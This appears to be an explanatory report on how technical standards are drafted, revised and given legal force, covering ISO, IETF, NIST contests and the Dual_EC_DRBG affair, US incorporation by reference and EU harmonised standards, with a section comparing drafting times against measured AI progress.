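ISO and the IEC also publish documents that need fewer steps than a full standard. One is the technical specification, which is for a subject that is still developing or a draft that failed to become a full standard. Like a standard, it can contain requirements. The participating members approve it by a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot, and the committee-draft stage is optional. There is no enquiry vote, so countries outside the committee do not vote on it. Two technical specifications may offer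 competing solutions to the same problem, which is useful when nobody yet knows which is better.

A publicly available specification is meant to meet an urgent market need, and it requires only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. In the 30-member committee above, 16 votes would be enough, compared with 20 for a technical specification. The committee can write the document itself or take one that another organisation has published, in which case the chair alone can start the eight-week ballot. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another kind of document, or ISO withdraws it.

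An international workshop agreement requires no national vote. Any organisation, including a company, can propose a workshop, subject to the technical management board's approval. The proposer helps choose the chair, and the organisers announce the workshop at least 90 days ahead. Anyone can register, although the organisers may limit numbers and charge a fee. The organisers should seek a balance of interests, but the only firm requirement for the result to count as international is that people from more than one country attend. The chair decides whether the participants agree. If they do, their text is published without further review unless someone appeals. Any affected party can appeal, which partly makes up for the missing vote. The agreement lasts no more than six years.

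The old fast track let outside organisations send a finished document directly to a vote on a full international standard. In October 2026 ISO replaced it with an adoption process, in which countries vote on a text they had no part in writing and can't amend. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must first agree, in a four-week ballot, to consider the document. It then goes to the normal 12-week enquiry vote with both of the usual tests. If it passes and needs no immediate technical changes, it can be published within six weeks, so the whole process can take about five months. If it does need such changes, the adoption ends, unless the proposer agreed beforehand to move the document into the ordinary procedure. Adoption works best when the original authors have already consulted widely.

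### Rough consensus and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the rules computers use to exchange data, works without national votes. Participants act as individuals, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The chair looks for "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in a room to hum for or against an idea. Under IETF guidance from 2014, the number of supporters is not decisive. An unanswered technical problem raised by five people can prevent rough consensus even if a hundred others are in favour, and a proposal with only five supporters can have rough consensus if its hundred opponents offer no technical argument.

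The IETF also relies on running code. An internet standard can reach the highest level only if it is widely used and has at least two independent implementations that work together. The first level usually requires no implementation, and many widely used protocols never go beyond it, but engineers often test drafts anyway. While the IETF was writing TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the encryption used for secure websites, browser makers tried early drafts on real traffic. Some network equipment dropped the connections because it didn't recognise the new format, so the working group made the new version look more like the old one. The project took about four years and 28 drafts.

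Running code can settle an argument about a protocol because two programs either exchange data correctly or don't, and a failed trial usually does little harm. A boiler committee can't find the highest safe pressure by having customers try different ones, because a failure could kill someone. A successful trial is also weak evidence that rare or delayed harms won't occur, just as ordinary testing can't establish that flight software is reliable.

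### Revising a published standard

ISO has long asked its members to review each international standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. From May 2027, committees will instead set a stability date, the end of the period in which they expect a document to stay the same. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. After that, a committee may confirm the standard for up to 12 years at a time, any number of times. A standard published in 2028 could therefore stay unchanged until 2045 after a single review, although the committee can start a revision at any time.

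A revision skips the proposal ballot but otherwise requires the same drafts and votes as a new standard, with the same 36-month limit. If a committee waits until a first edition is five years old and then uses the full three years, the rules will be eight years old when members vote on their replacement. An amendment opens only part of the text but needs the same votes, and ISO allows two amendments before requiring a new edition. Users with an urgent question can get a clarification within four weeks of the responsible group accepting it, but the clarification can only explain a requirement, not change it.

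A standards body should revise or reaffirm an American National Standard within five years, and ANSI withdraws its approval if neither has happened after ten. Reaffirmation requires a chance for public comment.

ASME now publishes a new edition of the boiler code every two years. Before 2013 it did so every three years and issued addenda in between. It can keep to this schedule because its committees are permanent and each edition changes only part of a very large text. Between editions it issues code cases, which permit alternatives to the printed rules, such as the use of a new alloy. A manufacturer can use a code case as soon as ASME approves it, if the local regulator agrees. Because code cases are optional, ASME can use them to allow something new quickly, but they are a poor way to prohibit something dangerous.

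The National Fire Protection Association can change a requirement between editions by issuing a tentative interim amendment. Three-quarters of the responsible committee must agree both that the change is right and that the matter is an emergency. The committee then reconsiders the change through the full process for the next edition.

The standard for aircraft software went much longer between editions. RTCA published DO-178B in December 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration did not recognise the new edition until 2013. The committee that wrote DO-178C only began work in 2005. In the meantime, developers started to use object-oriented programming, generate code automatically from models and prove some properties of software mathematically. Regulators dealt with these methods through policy papers and project-by-project agreements, and RTCA published clarifications.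 Much of what they learned went into supplements to DO-178C.

The main text changed surprisingly little in those 19 years, with the number of level A objectives rising only from 66 to 71. Tracing each requirement to a test makes sense in any programming language, so a process standard can outlast the tools in use when it was written. The delay hurt firms with new methods, which had to negotiate with regulators without a published list of what the regulators would accept.

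### Drafting time and the pace of AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent measurement of how fast frontier AI is changing. Staff from METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

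The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on this index (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate depends heavily on the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

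The table converts some drafting and revision times into equivalent progress at the earlier pace, using both the 1.4 and 1.9 estimates.

| Interval | Calendar time | Equivalent at 1.4 times | Equivalent at 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest ISO adoption of an outside document | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| One edition of the ASME code | 2 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| ISO's limit for reaching the approval stage | 3 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
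| Longest wait before ISO reviews a first edition | 5 years | 7 years | 9.5 years |

These figures assume a constant pace, but the pace may increase. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Drafting can also take longer than planned, and the European committees writing AI standards have already missed their deadlines.

Rules become outdated at different rates, which a capability index doesn't measure. A definition of a serious incident, or a duty to keep test records, could remain useful through several generations of models, much as DO-178B did through changes in programming. Numerical limits and lists of specific tests are more likely to become outdated. An ISO project registered in December 2023 would reach its 36-month limit in December 2026. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, nine months into that period.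 A committee that had chosen a measure such as perplexity would have missed most of what made o1 better. It could have changed the measure, but ISO requires a two-thirds vote of participating members to confirm a significant technical change to a working draft.

ISO has a procedure for standards that need frequent changes. A committee can ask for a maintenance agency to update part of a document, or publish the standard as a database. An AI standard could keep its definitions and duties in the main text and put its test lists and thresholds in the part that changes. The technical management board would have to approve how much authority the agency gets, including whether it could loosen a safety limit without a full vote.

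## How NIST develops standards and frameworks

NIST staff write or select the text of its documents, publish drafts for public comment and then make the final decision themselves. Countries and interest groups don't vote on the documents, so a single vote can't block one, but a document's quality depends heavily on where the staff got their evidence. They measure some things in their own laboratories. They have run public contests to choose encryption methods, and for company security practices they have brought companies together and compiled what the better ones already do.

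### Measurement

NIST's oldest method starts with a reference material, a sample whose properties NIST has carefully measured. In its early years it prepared cast iron for foundries, and it now sells more than a thousand materials, including peanut butter. The certificate for a sample of iron gives its carbon content and the uncertainty of that measurement. A foundry's chemist analyses the sample like any other batch. If the result is too far from the certified value, something is wrong with the foundry's equipment or procedure. A written test method then helps other laboratories follow the same procedure.

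For software, NIST can use a common set of data instead of a common sample. Its face recognition tests are free and open to any organisation in the world, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. In 2018 these included visa photos, mugshots, webcam images and selfies, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). A developer can usually submit a new version only once every four months, which makes it harder to raise a score by trial and error.

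The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and the user sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. NIST reports two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a company could make a poor product look good by quoting only one rate. To compare products fairly, NIST holds the false match rate constant, for example at one in a million, and compares the false non-match rates.

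The acceptable false match rate depends on the use. One false match per 100,000 comparisons may be fine at a passport gate, which compares each traveller with one photo. If police used the same setting to search a million mugshots, they could expect about ten wrong matches per search.

NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* notes that NIST reported in 2019 on demographic differences in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. Many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Accuracy also improved quickly in NIST's tests. The most accurate algorithm in 2014 failed to find the right person in 4% of searches, while the most accurate in 2018 failed in 0.2%.

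NIST sets no pass mark in these tests, so customers must decide how much error they can accept. The method works because NIST knows the right answer for every pair of photos and can keep the photos secret. The results are less informative about how well the software works with a camera in a dark car park, or about what a police officer does with a list of possible matches.

### The AES contest

By the 1990s the government's encryption standard, DES, was too weak. Its 56-bit key had about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Many cryptographers had also suspected for years that DES had a hidden weakness, because IBM had designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes.

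NIST announced an open contest to replace the Data Encryption Standard in January 1997 and took comments on the rules before inviting entries that September. Designers had to publish their algorithms in full and give up royalties if they won. In 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates and asked cryptographers to attack them.

Many of the attackers were entrants with an interest in eliminating rivals. Cryptographers in the audience at the first conference worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during its presentation. Attacks on some other entries were far too slow to use, but they still counted against a design because they were faster than trying every key. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explained NIST's choice of five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

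Nobody broke any of the finalists, so reviewers looked at how close the attacks had come. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks reached seven of Rijndael's ten rounds with a 128-bit key, and nine of Serpent's 32 rounds. Serpent had the larger safety margin but was considerably slower in software.

On October 2, 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recalls a rumour in Europe that IBM's MARS would win because IBM had worked with NIST on DES. He writes that Rijndael's consistently good performance, from large computers down to smart cards, was a significant factor in the choice. Rijndael had also been the clear favourite in a poll at the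 last AES conference, with 86 votes in favour against 59 for Serpent and 13 for MARS. It became the standard in November 2001, and cryptographers have published no practical attack on the full cipher.

A contest like this needs outsiders who can test the candidates with few resources and can prove it when they break one. It also helps that nobody is using the product yet, so a failure harms nobody. A cipher's survival is better evidence of its security, though not proof, if skilled people had the full design, several years and a good reason to attack it.

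### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST approved random number generators without holding a contest. These generators stretch a short random seed into a long stream of numbers, which encryption software uses to make secret keys. In June 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, which approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA through a committee writing a standard for banks. ISO had already published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005.

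It was an odd choice because it was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. Before NIST published it, cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands had also shown that its output wasn't quite random.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. Computers can do this quickly but have no practical way to reverse it. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number.

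An ordinary observer can't get from sQ back to s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. That person can calculate

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

and so learn the next secret number. The generator holds back 16 of the 256 bits in the x-coordinate, so the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities and checks them against the next output. About 32 bytes of output are enough to predict everything that follows, including encryption keys. Nobody without e can do this.

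Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the problem in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. NIST had printed values for P and Q without showing how they were chosen, so nobody could rule out that someone knew e. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised the talk that November and advised people not to use the generator. The standard's appendix described how users could make their own points, but a product had to use the printed ones to pass federal validation.

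NIST left the generator in the standard. Emails it later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. Another member of the drafting group answered that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The Times linked this to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days NIST advised against using it and reopened the standard for comment. RSA Security, which had made the generator the default in its widely used software toolkit, told customers to switch. In December Reuters reported that RSA had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed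 the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. Nobody has published e, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output, so there is no direct proof that the NSA had it, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

An attacker can also take over a back door. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that value, probably to read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015.

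NIST asked its outside advisory committee to investigate. The committee appointed a panel that included Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In its July 2014 report, the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside experts and keep better records of its decisions. The committee said NIST could still consult the NSA, as the law requires, but needed enough expertise to assess the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted procedures that included public comment periods, published responses to comments and regular reviews of old standards.

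These changes addressed a weakness that consensus rules alone had not fixed, since ISO and the banking committee had also approved the generator. An open, balanced committee can still accept an unexplained number if its members defer to the expert who supplied it.

### The post-quantum contest

NIST returned to open competition in 2016. A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so NIST asked for replacements. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists the main steps of the competition.

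| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round starts | 69 candidates |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 candidates |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First selections | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study |
| August 2024 | First standards | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA |
| March 2025 | Backup selected | HQC |

Dustin Moody, who leads the project, told CyberScoop that every round had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). Rainbow, a digital signature method, was one of the seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that he could recover a key for its lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop.

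NIST advanced SIKE even further, to a fourth round, in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core and used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew. SIKE's survival through more than four years of public review was weaker evidence of its security than it seemed, because few of the reviewers knew the mathematics needed to break it.

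NIST tries to limit the damage from such surprises by choosing algorithms that rest on different mathematics. Three of its four selections in 2022 used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA and HQC do not. NIST is still working on standards for HQC and for FALCON, which it selected in 2022. In May 2026 it moved nine more signature methods into the third round of a separate contest.

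On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on lattice problems like those behind the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack is faster than earlier ones only on lattices much larger than those in use. Outside cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). But they expect the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if these are less efficient. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

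The first standards came almost eight years after the call for candidates, and replacing old encryption takes even longer. Johnson reports that the federal government recently moved its target for the switch from 2035 to 2030.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

Laboratory tests and contests can't settle how a water company should organise its defences against hackers. In 2012 a bill to set security standards for critical infrastructure failed in the Senate, partly because business groups feared regulation. On February 12, 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to lead development of a voluntary framework and gave it one year to finish.

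NIST began by asking what companies already did, and received more than 200 responses. It then held five workshops around the country between April and November. Between workshops, staff sorted the suggestions and published their work in progress, including an outline in July and a full draft in October. The final version came out on February 12, 2014, the day it was due.

The framework lists outcomes to aim for and refers readers to existing standards for the technical details. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, has 106 outcomes, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that an organisation makes, protects and tests backups of its data. A hospital that backs up its records every night but has never tried to restore them would record that in its "current profile". Its "target profile" would include regular tests, and the hospital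 can compare the two profiles to list the work it needs to do.

NIST revised its Cybersecurity Framework in 2018 and again, more extensively, in 2024. The 2024 version added a "govern" function and extended the intended audience from critical infrastructure to all organisations. NIST used a similar process of workshops and drafts to develop its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST was able to develop the framework quickly by convening companies because they already had security teams, standards and years of experience with attacks, so it mainly had to organise what they knew. Getting broad agreement meant leaving out a minimum score, so a company can set itself an easy target, as it can under management system standards.

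### How NIST documents become binding

NIST is not a regulator, so any obligation to follow its documents has to come from someone else. Once the Secretary of Commerce approves a federal information processing standard, such as AES or the three post-quantum standards of 2024, federal agencies must follow it. This also affects suppliers, because agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must buy products that an accredited laboratory has tested and NIST has validated. Presidents can also order agencies to use a document. A 2017 executive order required them to use the Cybersecurity Framework, and another now directs them to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*).

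Contracts can also make NIST guidance mandatory. Special Publication 800-171 describes how companies should protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. It isn't binding by itself, but since the end of 2017 Pentagon contracts have required suppliers who handle such information to implement it. NIST replaced Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, with Revision 3 in 2024, but the Pentagon still enforces Revision 2, much as Illinois enforces a fixed edition of the boiler code.

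For years contractors mostly graded themselves. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so the score can fall as low as −203. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. An outside consultant told the company in 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until 2023, after federal investigators had subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

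The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check such claims. Level 1 has 15 basic practices, and level 2 has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds further requirements and requires a government assessment, according to SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Compliance Roadmap*. At level 2, a company needs at least 88 points (80%) and must fix any remaining gaps within 180 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

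The first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. The second, due a year later, was to require many level 2 contractors to hold a certificate from an independent assessor. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials feared the requirement would drive many firms out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half supported the pause. In October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme.

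Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some government-led evaluations to check compliance. The pause also hurt the private assessors, who had expected a large new market. In December, one Florida assessor sued the Pentagon, alleging that it had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

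## How governments give a private standard legal force

The Pentagon used contracts to make a NIST document binding on its suppliers, and a government can do the same with a privately written standard. Governments also have other ways to give a standard legal force, which differ mainly in whether a firm may use a method other than the standard's and what it risks by doing so.

| Route | Example | What a firm must do | If it departs from the standard |
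|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | ASME code in US nuclear rules | Follow a named edition | It breaks the law, unless the regulator approves an alternative |
| Recognition as an acceptable means of compliance | DO-178C for aircraft software | Meet the regulation by this method or another | It has to persuade the regulator that its own method works |
| Presumption of conformity | EU toy standards | Meet the law's safety requirements | It loses the presumption and may need an outside examiner |
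| Procurement | Pentagon cybersecurity contracts | Follow the document as a condition of the contract | It can lose the work, or face a fraud claim if it lied |
| Safe harbour | Ohio's data breach law | Nothing | It gives up a legal defence |
| Evidence of due care | Negligence cases | Take reasonable care | A jury may count the departure against it |

A 2018 Ohio law gives a company that suffers a data breach a defence against some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. Adopting a framework is voluntary, so the law gives companies a reason to follow good practice but does not require it. Courts may also find it hard to decide what counts as conforming to a framework that has no minimum score.

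Judges and juries can consider a standard even if no government has adopted it. Compliance usually helps a firm defend a negligence case but doesn't guarantee that it will win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable after two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

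### The US preference for private standards

The U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1996), or NTTAA, made voluntary consensus standards the default for federal agencies. It also requires agencies to consult the bodies that write these standards, and to take part in their work when that serves the public interest and fits the agencies' budgets. When an agency relies on the exception for standards that would be unlawful "or otherwise impractical" to use, the Office of Management and Budget includes the agency's reasons in a yearly report to Congress.

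The exception for impractical standards is broad. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 counts a standard as impractical if it would fail to meet the agency's needs, or would be more burdensome or less useful than another standard. The agency also still decides how much risk is acceptable. Before choosing a standard, it should consider how well the standard protects the public, whether small firms can comply, and whether the agency can enforce it. Where feasible, it should prefer performance requirements to design requirements.

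If no suitable consensus standard exists, Circular A-119 lets an agency use another private standard, ask a standards body to write one, or write its own. An agency could therefore put a document that a few companies wrote among themselves into a federal rule, although it wouldn't get the legal preference that consensus standards get. If a consensus body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, the agency should join that work instead of starting its own.

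Agencies rarely report using the exception. Reczek (2025), in *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, counted 83 government standards that agencies were using in place of consensus standards. The count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately, and subjects for which no similar consensus standard exists.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission accounts for three of the 83. It wrote its own bunk bed rules in 2000 because it wanted more protection against children getting trapped than ASTM's standard provided. Its newest exception concerns warning labels on packets of button batteries, which can kill a child who swallows one. Congress had specified what the labels must cover, and the commission's staff checked 14 existing standards and foreign rules and found none that met the law by itself. The commission wrote the labelling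 rule but incorporated a UL standard for the products that contain the batteries. An agency can therefore adopt the parts of a private standard that work and write the rest itself.

### Incorporation by reference

A regulation incorporates a standard by naming it instead of reprinting it, and the standard can then be as binding as the regulation's own text. Even so, law schools teach almost nothing about voluntary standards, as Coglianese (2022) points out.

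The procedure is in Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reprinted in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018). The office publishes the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. When an agency proposes a rule, it must summarise the standard and explain how people can get it. After the public comments, the agency sends the Director of the Federal Register a written request, at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and files a copy of the standard. The regulation must give the standard's title, date, edition and publisher, and make clear that following it is required. If the Director approves, the law treats the standard as though the government had printed it in full.

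The Director checks the paperwork and whether people can obtain the document. The agency decides technical questions, such as whether a boiler plate is thick enough. An agency normally can't incorporate its own publications, because the Federal Register could then become "a mere index to material published elsewhere", as the Office of the Federal Register wrote in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), which revised the procedure. Incorporation is therefore mainly for documents that someone else wrote.

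### The ASME code in nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) incorporates the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code in section 50.55a of its regulations, but it doesn't accept everything in the code. The NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026), a proposed rule from February, describes a three-step review. NRC engineers sit on the ASME committees and debate the technical case for each change. They then discuss the changes with colleagues at the agency, and NRC managers decide the agency's position on each one. Other committee members can outvote the NRC's engineers, but the NRC can still attach conditions when it adopts the edition.

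Its treatment of mechanical clamps shows why this matters. Plants can use these devices to repair piping. ASME's 2023 edition dropped four limits on where a plant may use them, in two cases because the NRC had already approved individual exceptions. The NRC proposed to keep all four. Plants could not use the clamps under that part of the code on:

- Class 1 piping, the code's most demanding category
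- pipes that form part of the containment boundary, which keeps radioactive material inside
- pipes larger than six inches
- pipes larger than two inches that run above 200°F or 275 psi

The NRC argued that a clamp may be safe in one place, but that many clamps on many joints could together weaken a system. ASME had generalised from approvals that the NRC had meant only for particular pipes.

ASME can also change the NRC's position by supplying evidence or revising its standard. In 2002 the NRC refused to let some inspection staff go five years between certifications, as ASME allowed, and kept the interval at three years. In August 2024 ASME sent evidence that better training and experience in other industries supported five years, and the NRC now agrees. ASME also rewrote its text on underwater welding to satisfy an NRC condition, so the NRC plans to stop applying that condition from the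 2023 edition onwards.

A plant owner can ask the NRC to approve an alternative to the code in a particular case. The NRC also reviews ASME's optional code cases and publishes lists of those it accepts and those it does not. Under this method, a private committee does much of the drafting but has relatively little final authority. The method depends on the regulator employing engineers who understand the code well enough to object to parts of it.

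### Medical devices and aircraft software

On February 2, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its 1996 rules on how medical device makers manage quality with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, a management system standard. Many manufacturers already followed that standard to sell abroad, so the change spares them from running two overlapping systems.

The FDA added requirements for records, labels and packaging, and US legal definitions override ISO's where they conflict. The FDA still does its own inspections and doesn't accept an ISO 13485 certificate in their place. Its inspectors can now also examine internal audit reports that they couldn't see under the old rules. The FDA continues to review the safety of devices separately, since a management system standard doesn't cover it.

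Aviation regulators give firms more choice. US regulations require that a failure which could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, but they don't make the software standard DO-178C compulsory. Federal Aviation Administration guidance recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. The European regulator's guidance does the same.

A developer may propose its own method, but most use DO-178C to avoid the uncertainty of negotiating with the regulator. In theory, recognition leaves room for new ideas, but the burden of being first can discourage companies from trying them. Recognition works best when the regulator has enough expert staff to assess an unfamiliar method in a reasonable time.

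### Why the law falls behind the standard

Under Office of the Federal Register rules, a federal regulation that incorporates a standard covers only the edition the Office's Director approved, not later amendments or revisions. An agency must therefore amend its regulation each time it wants to adopt a newer edition. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law by publishing a revision. It also gives the public a chance to comment on each change and gives firms a fixed text to work from.

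The law can lag years behind the standards it adopts. ASME published its 2021 boiler code in July 2021, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024) added it to the nuclear rules at the end of August 2024. In late July 2026, the 2021 edition was still the newest one in the regulation, according to eCFR's *Codes and standards*, although ASME had published two newer ones. The same section cites a 1991 standard for reactor safety systems that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has since revised several times. The edition of ISO 13485 that the FDA adopted was almost ten years old when the FDA's rule took effect.

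Recognition can be faster because the regulator only has to change its guidance. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration took about a year and a half to recognise DO-178C.

If a committee tightens a rule after an accident, firms can legally keep using the weaker version until the regulator adopts the change. If it drops an unnecessary requirement, firms keep paying to meet it until then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that its proposed update, including the new code cases, would save a net $9.5 million to $11.7 million, depending on the discount rate. But the delay also gave the commission time to review the 2023 edition and find the problem with the clamps.

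The NRC deliberately keeps some old editions in force. A nuclear plant's construction rules depend on the date of its permit, and the owner doesn't have to rebuild when ASME revises its code. The NRC's list of construction editions therefore goes back to 1963, and two neighbouring reactors can have different legal requirements. But the owner does have to update its inspection programme before each new inspection period, using the latest edition listed in the regulation 18 months before that period begins.

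Agencies have ways to reduce the delay. The Office of Management and Budget asks them to review incorporated standards every three to five years, and to explain why if they don't adopt the newest version. For uncontroversial updates, it suggests a direct final rule, which skips the separate proposal stage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used one for a group of ASME code cases that needed no conditions. It published the rule in September 2025, and the rule took effect four months later, on January 26, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

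Ohio's data breach law gives companies a legal defence if they conform to a recognised cybersecurity framework. When the publisher revises the framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version if they want to keep the defence, and the legislature doesn't have to vote again. Such automatic updates are easier to justify for an optional defence than for a rule with penalties.

### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

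EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The law on machinery, for example, requires that a driver can see well enough to operate a vehicle without endangering people nearby. It doesn't specify mirrors, cameras or the size of a blind spot. A 2012 regulation on standardisation sets out a process of several steps for supplying those details.

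The European Commission first drafts a request that describes the standard it needs and the legal requirements the standard should support, and sets a deadline. A committee of national governments votes on the request. The Commission then sends it to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which have a month to accept or refuse. They are private organisations, and the Commission can't force them to do the work, although it can help pay for it.

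A technical committee drafts the standard, often by adapting an ISO or IEC document. National standards bodies comment and vote, as they do at ISO. Since 2023, only national bodies from EU and other European Economic Area countries may take the key decisions on standards the Commission has requested. This mainly affected ETSI, where companies had voted directly. An annex to the standard lists which clauses are meant to satisfy which legal requirements.

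The Commission and the standards bodies then assess whether the text meets the request. Consultants working for the Commission usually examine drafts so that the committee can fix problems before the final vote. If the standard is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's record of laws and notices, and the presumption of conformity starts with that citation. A standard that CEN has published but the Commission hasn't cited may be useful to engineers, but it doesn't give a manufacturer this legal advantage.

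The standard remains voluntary, but the alternatives can be expensive. A toy maker that follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can assess its own product. If it uses another method, it has to send a sample to an independent body for examination. The presumption covers only the legal requirements the standard addresses, and national authorities can still take action against a product that turns out to be dangerous.

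Any EU government, or the European Parliament, can object that a harmonised standard doesn't meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then refuse to cite the standard, withdraw an existing citation, or restrict it. Like the NRC, it can accept most of a standard and reject one clause. In 2015 it restricted the citation of a standard for earth-moving machines, so that following the standard's test for the driver's view no longer gave manufacturers a presumption that the view was good enough. Most of the standard kept its legal effect.

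The EU's highest court addressed the legal status of these standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The building cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. James Elliott paid for repairs and then sued Irish Asphalt. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a standard written by a private body.

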